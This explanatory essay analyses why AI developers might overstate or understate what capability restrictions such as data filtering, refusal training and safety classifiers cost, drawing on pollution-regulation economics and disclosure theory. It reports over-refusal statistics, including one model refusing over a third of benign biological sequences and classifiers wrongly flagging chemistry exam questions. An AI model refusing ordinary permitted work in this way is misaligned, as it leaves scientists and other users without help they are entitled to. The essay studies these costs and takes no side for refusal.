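# Why AI developers may misreport what capability restrictions cost

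## What does a capability restriction cost, and why does the developer hold the figures?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large language models and sell access to them. These are AI systems that answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks for users. A capability restriction is a deliberate limit on what a model can do or may be used for. A developer may impose one during training, for example by keeping texts about dangerous pathogens out of the training data, or once the model is in use, by blocking requests for help with cyberattacks.

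The cost of a capability restriction is the performance, usage, money or time lost compared with the same system without it. Legislators need to know this cost when they consider making a safeguard compulsory, and customers need to know it when they choose between products. For commercial models, most of the available figures come from the developers, who have a commercial interest in how large the cost appears. Researchers usually call performance lost to safety measures an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the AI safety discussion forum LessWrong, cautions that "tax" can mislead because researchers use it for developer time and extra computing as well as money.

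### How developers restrict a model

A developer can restrict a capability as early as the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to keep a model from learning about biological threats. A multi-stage filter used a classifier to estimate the probability that each training document was unsafe, and dropped documents above a fixed threshold. The filtering counted as successful if the model knew much less about biological threats than an unfiltered one but had similar general knowledge. Most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some capabilities but lists expense, filtering errors and harm to dataset quality as drawbacks.

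Refusal training happens after the model has learned from its data. The developer trains it on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests by itself. For models that reason in writing before they answer, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method that pairs each malicious prompt with a worked-out safety analysis ending in a refusal.

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests to a model or the model's answers and blocks or redirects those it flags, leaving the model itself unchanged. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed one classifier on requests to Anthropic's Claude and another on its answers. The second scores the text as Claude produces it and can stop an answer partway through. A developer can also send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, an arrangement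 known as a fallback.

Other restrictions concern the conditions under which a model works. A developer might erase the model's memory between sessions, withhold information from it about its training and oversight, or end every task after an hour unless a person renews it.

Developers often combine several of these, which makes it harder to measure the loss from any one of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from the training corpus. The company then trained two "teacher" models, one for capability and one for safety, and merged what they had learned into the final product.

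### The formula and its free choices

In its simplest form the calculation is a subtraction:

restriction cost = score of the comparison model − score of the restricted model

The comparison model is the unrestricted version against which one measures the restricted model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax in this way, as a model's score on a suite of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. Where tasks differ in importance, each needs a weight:

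restriction cost = Σ wᵢ × (uᵢ − rᵢ)

Here uᵢ and rᵢ are the unrestricted and restricted models' scores on task i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The formula doesn't specify the comparison model, the tasks and their weights, or the measure, so whoever does the calculation has to choose them.

The measured cost of a restriction depends on the comparison model. Sharma and colleagues compared Claude with and without classifiers, but both versions had already gone through refusal training, so their figures leave out the cost of that training. Anthropic also has "helpful-only" models, which it trains to be useful but not to avoid harm. Measured against one of those, the cost of all the safeguards together would probably be higher. An evaluator could compare Beam with the model as it was before either teacher existed, with the capability teacher, or with a final model built without the safety teacher,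 though the company may never have made that last one. All of these would have learned from the same filtered data, so none of the comparisons would measure what the filtering cost.

The choice of test tasks matters because restrictions are usually narrow. Blocking advanced virology will have almost no effect on a model's score on school mathematics and history, but it will almost entirely determine the score on a set of virology questions.

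The cost of a restriction is usually measured in benchmark points, which do not translate easily into money. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, suggested measuring it in computing power instead in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post that appeared on LessWrong in January 2023. If the safer model needs T% more computing to regain the old score, the tax is T%. A model that must write two answers every time and keep the better one therefore has a tax of 100%. This measure works for a model that has become somewhat worse at a task, but not for a blocked request, because extra computing will not produce an answer.

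The formula allows the cost to be zero or negative. According to a 2023 argument, constraints are often what makes a language model worth buying. A raw model can continue a text in any direction and is nearly useless to a business. Training it to give only helpful answers removes most of what it could have written, but customers prefer the result because they value reliability more than range. Some capabilities, such as planning billions of years ahead, may have no buyers. Leike reports evidence that fits this argument. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred a version of InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, with 1.3 billion parameters to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion. But he adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may have their own cost. The argument is strong for constraints that customers want, but much weaker for constraints that leave a scientist's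 legitimate questions unanswered.

Some definitions exclude such gains. *SAVeR²* defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance, or zero if performance rises. Suppose safety training lowers a model's mathematics score by 3 points and raises its programming score by 3. The average loss is zero, but setting the gain to zero before averaging makes it 1.5 points.

### A worked example

Suppose a restriction lowers a model's score by 40 points on 5% of customers' tasks and doesn't change it on the rest. The average loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2 points, which most people would call small. But if the restriction affects 90% of a biologist's tasks, her average loss is 0.9 × 40 = 36 points, and she may well look for another product.

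Both figures can be true of the same model, because they differ only in how they weight customers' tasks. If biologists send about one task in eighteen and nobody else runs into the restriction, their 36 points average out to 2 across all customers.

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers against chemical weapons on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rate of wrong flags also depends on how broad the restriction is. With the rules from an earlier experiment, the same improved method wrongly flagged about 1.74% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic.

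### What outsiders can observe

A drop in benchmark scores is only one kind of cost. Measuring it requires testing the model both with and without the restriction. Anyone with an account can test the restricted model, but outsiders don't have access to the unrestricted version.

Wrongly blocked requests are easier to count, because a tester can send harmless requests and note the refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes a system for screening genetic designs, tested how three Claude models assessed biological sequences, some from toxins and some benign. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of the benign sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were much closer on the toxins, refusing 82.8% and 76.4%. The share of toxins that a model correctly caught changed by an order of magnitude when each refusal was counted as a verdict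 of "hazardous" instead of being left out. A test of this kind doesn't measure how many paying customers submit such sequences.

Outsiders mostly cannot see computing overhead. Customers see the price and speed of the service, which need not reflect the developer's own costs. Sharma and colleagues put the overhead of their classifiers at 23.7% by applying cost estimates to a sample of Claude.ai traffic and assuming an efficient implementation. The one-off expense of building a safeguard is also mostly hidden from outsiders. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT had cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3.

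Lost revenue is even harder to estimate, because it depends on sales that never took place. Leike recounts that OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses, and that rivals with fewer safeguards spread more widely, though the products also differed in other ways. In February 2026, President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has warned investors that the dispute may lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The public knows that the restriction put sales at risk, but not how much the agencies would otherwise have spent.

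A capability restriction can also delay a model's release and set the developer back against competitors. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* treats this delay as separate from performance and expense, because a safety method can be cheap and produce an excellent model but still be so hard to get right that the model arrives late. According to Leike, OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions, and later about three months for comparable work. Outsiders can look up when a model was released, but only internal plans, if anything, would show when the company would have released it without the safeguard.

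### Why the developer holds the figures

Anyone trying to calculate these costs properly would want the unrestricted model, logs of customer requests, and revenue broken down by customer and type of task. Usually only the developer has all of this, mostly for ordinary reasons. Publishing the unrestricted model would defeat the restriction, the logs contain private conversations, and detailed sales figures would help competitors.

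Some people outside the developer could also measure a restriction's effects. Anthropic says it gives some users access to models whose output its classifiers do not restrict, and those users could in principle run the same tasks with and without the classifiers. Academic researchers can train small matched models, though they learn little from this about a particular commercial product.

Revenue has also become less secret. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to sell shares to the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports the filing's revenue figure for the first half of the year as $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. But if a safeguard drove customers away, the total would not show how much revenue that cost, because other things affect sales too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator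 Zvi Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and considers the growth disappointing. He mentions trouble over data retention with the model Claude Fable, users' dislike of several Opus models, an impressive rival from OpenAI and possibly the season.

### Four ways to get a misleading figure

Odd figures often have causes other than the developer's interests, though outsiders can seldom repeat the calculation to check. One example is the restriction described earlier, which lowers the score by 2 points on average and by 36 for a biologist.

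The developer might know that the average is 2 and publish 1, which is deliberate misstatement. Or it might publish the correct average and withhold its result for biologists, which is selective reporting. Selective reporting can happen without a plan to deceive, for instance because staff look harder for mistakes in an unwelcome result than in a welcome one. It is not always easy to distinguish from ordinary summary. For example, Sharma and colleagues put the 0.38 points in their abstract and the chemistry rates in an appendix, but they also say in the main text that the effect is more noticeable for chemistry.

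Honest mistakes are fairly common where nobody stands to gain from them. Leike's post makes a small one when it puts the alignment tax at 40% for a model that has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks. By his own rule, two answers mean 100% extra computing, so four mean 300% extra, and a tenth of that is 30%. The mistake overstates the alignment tax, which doesn't help his argument for low alignment taxes. A developer could make a similarly innocent mistake by sampling too few biologists.

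Finally, the developer may define cost differently from its customers. If it regards a refusal as the restriction working as intended, it may score only the tasks that the model answers and report a loss close to zero. A customer who counts every unanswered question as a failure will calculate a much higher figure from the same records. Neither has made a mistake, and the disagreement disappears once both state what they counted.

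A published figure of 1 point looks the same whether the developer lied or drew a poor sample. To tell which happened, one has to find out what the developer had already measured when it published the figure.

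## When does a developer gain by reporting a high cost, and when by reporting a low one?

The developer usually holds the only figures, so it could report a different cost from the one it measured. Whether it would gain by reporting a higher or lower cost depends on how the recipient will use the number. Economists first worked this out for polluting factories, whose owners know much better than the government what it would cost to pollute less.

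### Permits and fees

Kwerel (1977), in *To Tell the Truth*, studied a regulator that must ask firms for their costs before deciding how strict to be. If the regulator uses the answers to decide how many pollution permits to issue, firms gain by overstating their costs, because a regulator that thinks cutting pollution is expensive will issue more permits. If it uses the answers to set a fee on each unit of pollution, firms gain by understating their costs, because a regulator that thinks cutting pollution is cheap will expect a small fee to be enough. Caffera and Stranlund, in *Imperfectly Enforceable Pollution Tax with Asymmetric Information*, describe both incentives in Kwerel's model as unbounded, meaning that a firm always expects to gain more by misstating its costs further.

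Suppose that a group of firms would emit 10 units of pollution without regulation. When they emit e units, cutting one more costs them 10 − e, so the first cuts are almost free and the last ones cost nearly 10. Each extra unit of pollution does damage worth e. The regulator knows the damage but not the firms' costs. If the firms report their costs truthfully, the regulator issues 5 permits, because that is where one more cut would cost as much as the damage it prevents (10 − e = e). The firms then trade the permits at a price of 5, which is what cutting one more unit would cost them.

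If the firms report a cost of 14 − e, the regulator solves 14 − e = e and issues 7 permits. At 7 units of pollution, the true cost of another cut is 3, so the price of a permit falls to 3. The firms spend 4.5 on cutting pollution and 21 on permits, a total of 25.5. If they had told the truth, they would have spent 12.5 and 25, a total of 37.5. If they reported 20 − e, they would get 10 permits, as many as they could use, at a price of zero.

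With a fee, the firms would instead understate the cost of cutting pollution and report 6 − e. The regulator solves 6 − e = e, expects pollution of 3 units and sets the fee at 3. But the firms cut pollution only as long as cutting costs less than the fee, so they emit 7 units and spend 25.5, just as they did when they overstated the cost. In both cases the combined cost of pollution damage and cutting pollution rises from 25 to 29.

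A law that requires AI developers to block certain uses resembles the permit scheme. If legislators base the requirements partly on the costs developers report, a high figure may lead to a looser law. The closest equivalent to a fee would be a charge for each dangerous use that a developer lets through, set just high enough to make blocking worthwhile. Developers would then gain by reporting a low cost, because that would lower the charge.

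### Making the truth the cheapest report

Kwerel's remedy was to combine permits with a subsidy. The regulator issues permits as before, but promises to buy back any that the firms don't need, at the marginal cost they reported for that number of permits. Reporting 14 still gets the firms 7 permits, but the regulator offers 14 − 7 = 7 for each, so nobody will sell one for less and the market price is 7. Reporting 6 gets them 3 permits and a buy-back price of 3, but permits are so scarce that the market price is 10 − 3 = 7. If the firms tell the truth, the price is 5. Montero (2006) explains in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons* that the market price is always the higher of the buy-back price and the true cost of another cut, and that it is lowest when the reports are true.

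This works only if the firms pay a competitive price for their permits. Montero shows that if the regulator gives the permits away, the firms gain by exaggerating as much as they can. In the example, a report of 14 would bring them 7 free permits. They would emit 3 units, sell the other 4 permits back for 28, spend 24.5 on cutting pollution and make a profit of 3.5. Auctions have a similar weakness, because bidders can ask for fewer permits than they want to keep the price down. If they expect a price near zero, they gain by exaggerating their costs beforehand, buying many permits and selling them back to the government.

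Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, also point out that Kwerel's firms do best by telling the truth only if they expect the others to do so. They propose a tax that makes honesty each firm's best choice whatever the others report. Each firm's tax equals the total damage plus the other firms' costs, adjusted by an amount the firm cannot influence. A firm therefore minimises its own costs, including the tax, by minimising the total cost to everyone.

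Montero's own scheme is an auction in which the regulator uses the firms' reports to set the price, then refunds part of the money. With the damage assumed in the example, the right refund is half. The table below shows the total the firms would spend on cutting pollution and on permits or fees under each of these rules.

| Rule | Report of 6 | Report of 10 (true) | Report of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
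| Permits at the market price | 45.5 | 37.5 | 25.5 |
| Fee | 25.5 | 37.5 | 45.5 |
| Permits at the market price, with buy-back | 45.5 | 37.5 | 45.5 |
| Free permits | 24.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| Free permits, with buy-back | 24.5 | 12.5 | −3.5 (a profit) |
| Permits at a price set from the reports | 33.5 | 37.5 | 53.5 |
| Permits at a price set from the reports, half refunded | 29 | 25 | 29 |

When a regulator sells permits at a price set from firms' reports, firms can profit by understating their costs, even though the regulator is still limiting the quantity of pollution. Firms that exaggerate get more permits, but they have to pay 7 for each. Firms don't always overstate costs under a limit and understate them under a fee, because their incentive depends on how the report changes what they pay.

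*Tell the Truth or Not* (Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2019) tested three of these rules on 623 students at a Malaysian university. Each student played a firm in an industry of one, two or three firms and reported how much the firm would emit without regulation, the only thing the regulator didn't know about its costs. Students overstated these emissions when permits were free and understated them when they had to pay a price set from the reports. With Montero's refund, they almost always told the truth. But in industries of two or three firms, the reports were close to the truth even without a refund, because a single firm had little influence on what it paid.

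A regulator can also discourage lies by holding firms to what they report. Caffera and Stranlund describe Bulckaen's (1997) argument that firms facing a fee will understate their costs only to a point if they must then cut pollution as far as their reports imply. In the example, a report of 6 would oblige the firms to emit only 3 units, and cutting that far would cost them much more than they admitted. Their best report would be about 6.7, which is still false but much closer to the truth than zero. Caffera and Stranlund add that this depends on enforcement, because if the expected fine is low enough, firms may understate their costs and then pollute more than their reports allow. Similarly, a regulator could require AI developers to adopt any restriction they describe as nearly free.

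The students knew exactly how the regulator would use their reports, whereas legislators asking about AI safeguards seldom announce a formula. Dasgupta and colleagues write in a note that firms that don't know the formula might tell the truth for lack of a better strategy, but would more likely exaggerate. They offer no proof, but the guess seems reasonable for AI developers who oppose a law and know only that a high figure makes the law less attractive.

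### Statements that nobody can check

Much of what developers say about costs goes to people who form an opinion and act on it, rather than into a formula. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to make and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when the speaker would like the listener to believe something other than the truth, cheap talk in effect reveals only a range within which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in part of the proof and confirmed the theorem.

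Suppose that a restriction lowers a model's benchmark score by between 0 and 10 points, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the true loss and wants a legislator's estimate of it to be 1 point too high. It dislikes an estimate above that target as much as one equally far below it. The legislator knows all this except the true loss. If she took reports at face value, a developer with a loss of 5 points would report 6. If she subtracted 1 to correct for this, it would report 7. She therefore cannot rely on any exact figure.

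She can still learn whether the loss is above or below 3 points. If the developer says "low", she estimates 1.5, the middle of the lower range, and if it says "high", she estimates 6.5, the middle of the upper range. A developer with a true loss of 3 would like her to think 4, which is halfway between the two estimates, so it doesn't care which word it uses. A developer with a smaller loss prefers to say "low", because 6.5 is further than 1.5 from the estimate it wants her to have, and one with a larger loss prefers to say "high" for the opposite reason, so neither gains by lying.

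How much she can learn from the developer depends on how far their interests differ. If the developer wanted her estimate to be only half a point too high, it could credibly tell her which of three ranges the cost falls in. If it wanted her estimate to be at least 2.5 points too high, she could learn nothing from its report. She could also learn nothing from a company that wants the highest figure anyone will believe, whatever the true cost, as a company determined to stop a law might.

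In this model, a legislator who understands the developer's interests estimates the loss correctly on average, but imprecisely. The imprecision can hurt the developer too. If its true loss is 2.9 points, it can only say "low", and she will estimate 1.5, so it would do better if it could prove the exact figure.

### Why a developer might stay silent

Sometimes the developer can prove its figure, for instance by letting an outside laboratory repeat the tests. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such cases to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. In these models, speakers cannot lie but can withhold what they know. In the simplest version, they end up revealing everything, even unwelcome results.

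Imagine four developers whose restrictions lower their benchmark scores by 1, 3, 5 and 7 points. Customers know these four figures but not which belongs to whom, and they prefer products that lose less. If all the developers stay silent, customers assume each has lost 4 points. The developers with losses of 1 and 3 would do better to publish proof. Customers then assume an average loss of 6 for the remaining two, so the developer with a loss of 5 publishes as well. Customers can then infer that the last developer lost 7. If the developers instead wanted to convince a regulator that restrictions greatly reduce performance, the one with a loss of 7 would publish first and the one with a loss of 1 would be the last still silent.

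This reasoning requires customers to know that a silent developer has a figure to hide. Dye showed in 1985 that bad news can stay hidden if the silent party may have no information. Suppose each of the four developers has an even chance of never having measured its loss. Those that measured 1 or 3 still publish. A silent developer may have measured nothing, with a true loss of 1, 3, 5 or 7, or it may be hiding a measured loss of 5 or 7. These six possibilities are equally likely and average about 4.7, so developers that measured 5 or 7 look better by saying nothing. A system card that gives no figure for a restriction's cost is similarly hard to interpret, because the developer may never have run the comparison.

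Readers may also be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold a fact and a receiver had to act on what she heard. Senders disclosed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were right on average. A column on the economics site VoxEU about such experiments argues that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

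Real statements often fall between cheap talk and proof. A company can publish a false figure, but it may face legal penalties or lose customers if someone finds out. The larger these losses would be, the smaller the exaggeration that is worth the risk.

### When a large sacrifice looks good

So far, reporting a high cost has mainly helped a developer against a regulator. It can also help a developer convince people that it cares about safety. This follows from the theory of costly signalling, which Spence set out in 1973 using the example of education. A degree can show employers that an applicant is able, even if she learned nothing useful, as long as less able people would find it too hard to get one.

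A developer that wants credit for its restraint gains if people think the restriction was expensive. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $60 million to any developer. Blocking a risky use would cost a cautious developer $40 million and a reckless one $80 million, because the reckless one has built more of its business on that use. Only the cautious developer will block it, so the public can tell them apart. If blocking cost each of them $10 million, both would do it, and the public couldn't tell which one was cautious.

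But the public learns something only if it can see roughly what the developer gave up. Otherwise a reckless developer could lose $10 million by blocking an unimportant use and claim to have lost $80 million. Occasionally a customer makes the sacrifice visible, as the US government did when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

Safety branding, the use of a reputation for safety to win customers, staff, investors or political goodwill, can push the reported cost down or up. A hospital buying an AI system wants to hear that the safeguards won't get in its doctors' way. Someone who wants to work for a responsible company may be more impressed to hear that the developer turned down a large contract.

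A developer can truthfully satisfy both by telling the hospital about performance and the job applicant about money. For example, the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested on Claude hardly raised refusals but added noticeably to computing costs. The first result would reassure a customer, and the second would support a claim that the company had made a sacrifice. Sharma and colleagues report both results, but a company could easily mention only one on a sales page or in a speech.

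Customers may also have reason to want a restriction removed. If a developer charges more for a less restricted version, it gains by telling them that the restriction makes the ordinary version much less useful.

### How AI developers differ from the firms in these models

Kwerel assumed that there were many firms, none of which could influence the price of permits. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, and each can have a large effect on what legislators believe about costs. The students in the experiment by Requate and colleagues were fairly honest even in groups of two or three, but misreporting directly changed what they paid, whereas an AI company faces no such charge for giving legislators an inflated estimate.

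Competition between a few firms can also reverse the incentive to exaggerate costs. A developer that has already built a safeguard might want the law to require it, because its rivals would then have to pay to build it too. It would gain by telling legislators that the safeguard is cheap. The firms in Kwerel's model have no such reason to understate costs under a permit scheme, because they care only about their own expenses.

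Kwerel also assumed that a unit of pollution from one factory is equivalent to a unit from another. Dasgupta and colleagues warn that his scheme becomes much harder to run without this assumption, because each firm would generally face its own permit price. AI restrictions are even less interchangeable. Blocking advanced virology in one company's model does nothing to prevent cyberattacks with another's, so it is unclear what a tradable permit would cover.

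The firms in the worked example report their costs once, whereas AI developers deal with the same customers and legislators year after year. Repeated dealings give developers a reason to be honest, since people who have caught a company exaggerating will be harder to convince next time. But people can catch it only if the true figure comes out, and for restriction costs it often doesn't. Repeated dealings can also encourage exaggeration, because a developer that admits this year's restriction cost little may face a stricter one next year.

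A public statement about costs also reaches several audiences. Suppose that exaggerating a loss by 1 point would save a developer $5 million through lighter regulation but cost it $5 million in sales. The developer would gain by exaggerating to legislators in private, but not by publishing the same figure where customers could see it. A public figure may therefore deserve more trust than a private one. This reason for trust is weaker if legislators hear about lost revenue while customers hear about benchmark scores, because the developer can then exaggerate one without affecting the other.

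Finally, most of these models assume that the speaker knows the truth, but an AI developer may not know how many sales it has lost to a restriction. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that the speaker first decides what to find out. Finding out usually takes resources, and a developer that can credibly say only whether its loss is above or below 3 points has less reason to pay for an exact measurement. It might also avoid a test that could produce an unwelcome result. If it then publishes a wrong figure, that figure may be an honest guess.

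The table below shows which way each use of a figure would push a developer that chose its report purely for gain.

| Audience | Use of the report | Predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators considering a compulsory safeguard | Weighing its cost against the harm it prevents | High if the developer opposes the law; low if it already has the safeguard and wants rivals to need it too |
| Regulator setting a charge for dangerous uses | Choosing the smallest charge that makes blocking worthwhile | Low |
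| Government compensating developers for a restriction | Deciding how much to pay | High |
| Customers choosing between products | Judging how well the restricted model will work | Low |
| Customers offered a less restricted version | Deciding whether it is worth a higher price | High |
| Investors | Estimating future sales and profits | Low, though legal duties to warn of risks push the other way |
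| Staff and the public | Judging whether the developer takes safety seriously | High for money given up; low if they mainly want reassurance that the product still works |
| All of these at once, through one published figure | Each for its own purpose | Unclear, because the incentives partly cancel out |

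## Have firms overstated costs when resisting regulation?

A firm that opposes a law gains if legislators think the law would be expensive, as in Kwerel's model of pollution permits. Testing whether firms have acted on this incentive requires a forecast from before a law took effect and a measurement of what it later cost. Researchers have assembled such pairs for a few dozen environmental and workplace safety rules, many of them American, but there are almost none for AI.

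### Forecasts and later costs

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compares government agencies' cost forecasts for 25 rules with later estimates, usually by independent researchers, of what firms actually spent. Eighteen of the rules came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The paper counts a forecast as accurate if the later estimate fell within 25% of it or within its stated margin of error. By that standard, the agencies overestimated the total cost of 12 rules, underestimated it for 2 and were accurate for 5. There was too little evidence to judge the other 6.

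The abstract of the 1999 paper mistakenly gives the number of underestimates as 6, which is the paper's count for unit costs (the cost of removing one unit of pollution). The journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), expands the sample to 28 rules. Estimates of total cost were too high for 14 of them and too low for 3.

An agency can overestimate a rule's total cost even when its estimate of the unit cost is right. Suppose it expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in all. The total will be only $10 million if the equipment costs half as much as expected, or if only 50 factories install it. In the first case the public still gets all the clean air it was promised, but in the second it gets about half. The EPA's estimates of unit cost were too high for 3 rules, too low for 4 and accurate for 4, which doesn't look like exaggeration. Its estimates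 of total cost were too high mainly because the rules removed less pollution than it had expected.

Other reviews have found a similar but weaker pattern. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) summarises several, including a 2005 review by the White House's Office of Management and Budget and a 2006 study of British rules by MacLeod and colleagues. The most recent review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), covers 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. The table leaves out rules on which the reviewers could not reach a verdict.

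| Review | Forecast too high | About right | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999, total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999, unit cost | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Fraas and colleagues, 2021, total cost | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fraas and colleagues, 2021, unit cost | 4 | 0 | 2 |

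These reviews overlap. The Office of Management and Budget, for instance, took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. Fraas and colleagues had so little evidence that they declined to say whether costs generally turn out higher or lower than the EPA predicts. Several of their conclusions cover only one state or one type of plant.

The reviewers were not fully independent either. The EPA partly funded the 1999 study and employed Simpson and two of the 2021 review's three authors.

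Nearly all of these forecasts are the regulators' own. Harrington and colleagues left out industry's forecasts because firms might have inflated them for strategic reasons. The table therefore offers little direct evidence of whether firms exaggerate. It may offer some indirect evidence, because agencies get most of their cost data from the industries they regulate. Harrington and colleagues describe a study of the EPA's water pollution rules from 1972 to 1978, which found that the affected industries submitted most of the comments on the rules and almost all the detailed ones. Between the first draft and the final version, the EPA loosened the rules and raised its cost estimates. The firms may have exaggerated their costs, or they may have corrected estimates that were too low.

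### Why the forecasts were too high

The best-known explanation for overestimates is that firms find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. In 1990 Congress ordered power stations to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions. Forecasters assumed that scrubbers, which clean the gas leaving a chimney, would remove 80 to 85% of the sulphur dioxide, but they typically removed about 95%. Engineers also expected older boilers to burn coal mixtures with no more than 5% low-sulphur coal, but found they could burn mixtures with up to 40%.

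Sometimes the innovation is simple. Before US regulators limited the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they had an estimate that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three.

Agencies also misjudged what would have happened without the rule. OSHA overestimated workers' exposure to asbestos before its 1972 standard, so it overestimated how much firms would have to do to comply. In other cases, firms didn't comply. Steelmakers spent far less than expected on OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many had not fully implemented it. Low spending due to noncompliance doesn't show that a rule was cheap to follow, and may even mean that firms found compliance too expensive.

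Agencies' own habits can also make cost estimates too high. A court may strike down a rule if the agency cannot show that firms can meet it, so agencies tend to base their estimates on existing technology and to err on the high side. Estimates that are too low get corrected more often, because firms complain loudly about them and have no reason to complain about high ones. Agencies may also soften a rule at the last minute without revising the cost estimate.

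Several of these explanations would apply even to an honest firm. If a regulator asks what a rule would cost, an engineer may quote the price of equipment already on the market, since it makes little sense to design something better for a rule that may never pass. Harrington and colleagues add that when firms protest that a rule would ruin them, the protests can delay it long enough for someone to invent a cheaper method. The firms then appear to have exaggerated, although their original forecast might have been about right if the rule had taken effect at once.

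Regulators can also underestimate costs when new technology falls short of their expectations. The EPA expected large volumes of fuel made from grasses and farm waste to help refiners meet its 2010 renewable fuel standard. Producers never supplied those volumes, and Fraas and colleagues conclude that the EPA probably underestimated the cost.

### Could unbiased forecasts produce the same pattern?

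Simpson argues that counting overestimates cannot show bias, because forecasts that are right on average can still be too high most of the time. For example, ten rules might each be forecast to cost $100 million. If nine end up costing $80 million and one costs $280 million, nine of the ten forecasts were too high, but the forecast total of $1 billion was correct.

Regulatory costs may well be skewed in this way. Total cost is the cost per unit multiplied by the number of units, and a product of two uncertain numbers tends to have a few very large values. In Simpson's example, both numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and about 60% of the products are below the average.

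He raises a related objection to averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost. Suppose that a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the agency forecasts 100. The ratio will be either 2 or ⅔, which averages 1⅓. It looks as if the agency overestimates costs by a third, even though its forecast equals the average of the two possible costs.

Simpson therefore tested 18 rules another way, by fitting a straight line that predicts the later cost from the forecast. If forecasts are unbiased, the line should have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The slope was 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, and the intercept was −0.092, with a standard error of 0.132. Neither differs from its unbiased value by more than chance would explain.

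This is a weak test, as he admits. With so few rules, the true slope could plausibly lie between about 0.77 and 1.13, so he could have missed a moderate bias. Only one of the 18 rules came from the EPA, and eight came from the Netherlands, which has unusually good statistics. He could also use only rules with clear figures, and agencies may have analysed those more carefully than the rest. His argument about skewed costs is stronger than his regression. It means that 12 overestimates against 2 would not prove bias even in a much better sample.

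Simpson thinks the larger problem is that the forecasts are inaccurate. Across the 18 rules he examined, the forecast ranged from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times as much. A legislator who divided every official forecast by a standard factor would still be badly wrong about most individual rules.

### Industry's forecasts beside the agency's

Comparing firms' cost forecasts with the regulator's for the same rule can help show whether firms exaggerate. Both sides face the same surprises, such as a new invention, so a consistent gap between their forecasts needs another explanation. The consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett made this comparison in 1980 for spending on pollution equipment. According to Simpson, industry's forecasts were too high for four of five rules and the EPA's for three. Industry's overestimates were somewhat larger, though Harrington and colleagues doubt that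 the spending data were detailed enough to support the comparison. In 2002 Anderson and Sherwood looked at 17 rules on fuels and vehicles. The EPA's forecasts were usually too high, but they tended to be closer than industry's to the price changes that followed.

Hodges (1997) found a more dramatic result in a study of 12 rules that relied mostly on industry's forecasts. The forecast exceeded the later figure for every rule and was more than double it for 11. *Overestimating the Costs of Compliance with Environmental Regulation* (Arros and Brownlee, 2015) reprints his figures. Some of his comparisons are weak. For the coke oven standard, he compares a forecast of $200 million to $1 billion with an outcome of $160 million, but incomplete compliance explains much of the gap. For CFC refrigerants, he compares one forecast with a later forecast for a stricter rule, so neither figure is a measured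 cost.

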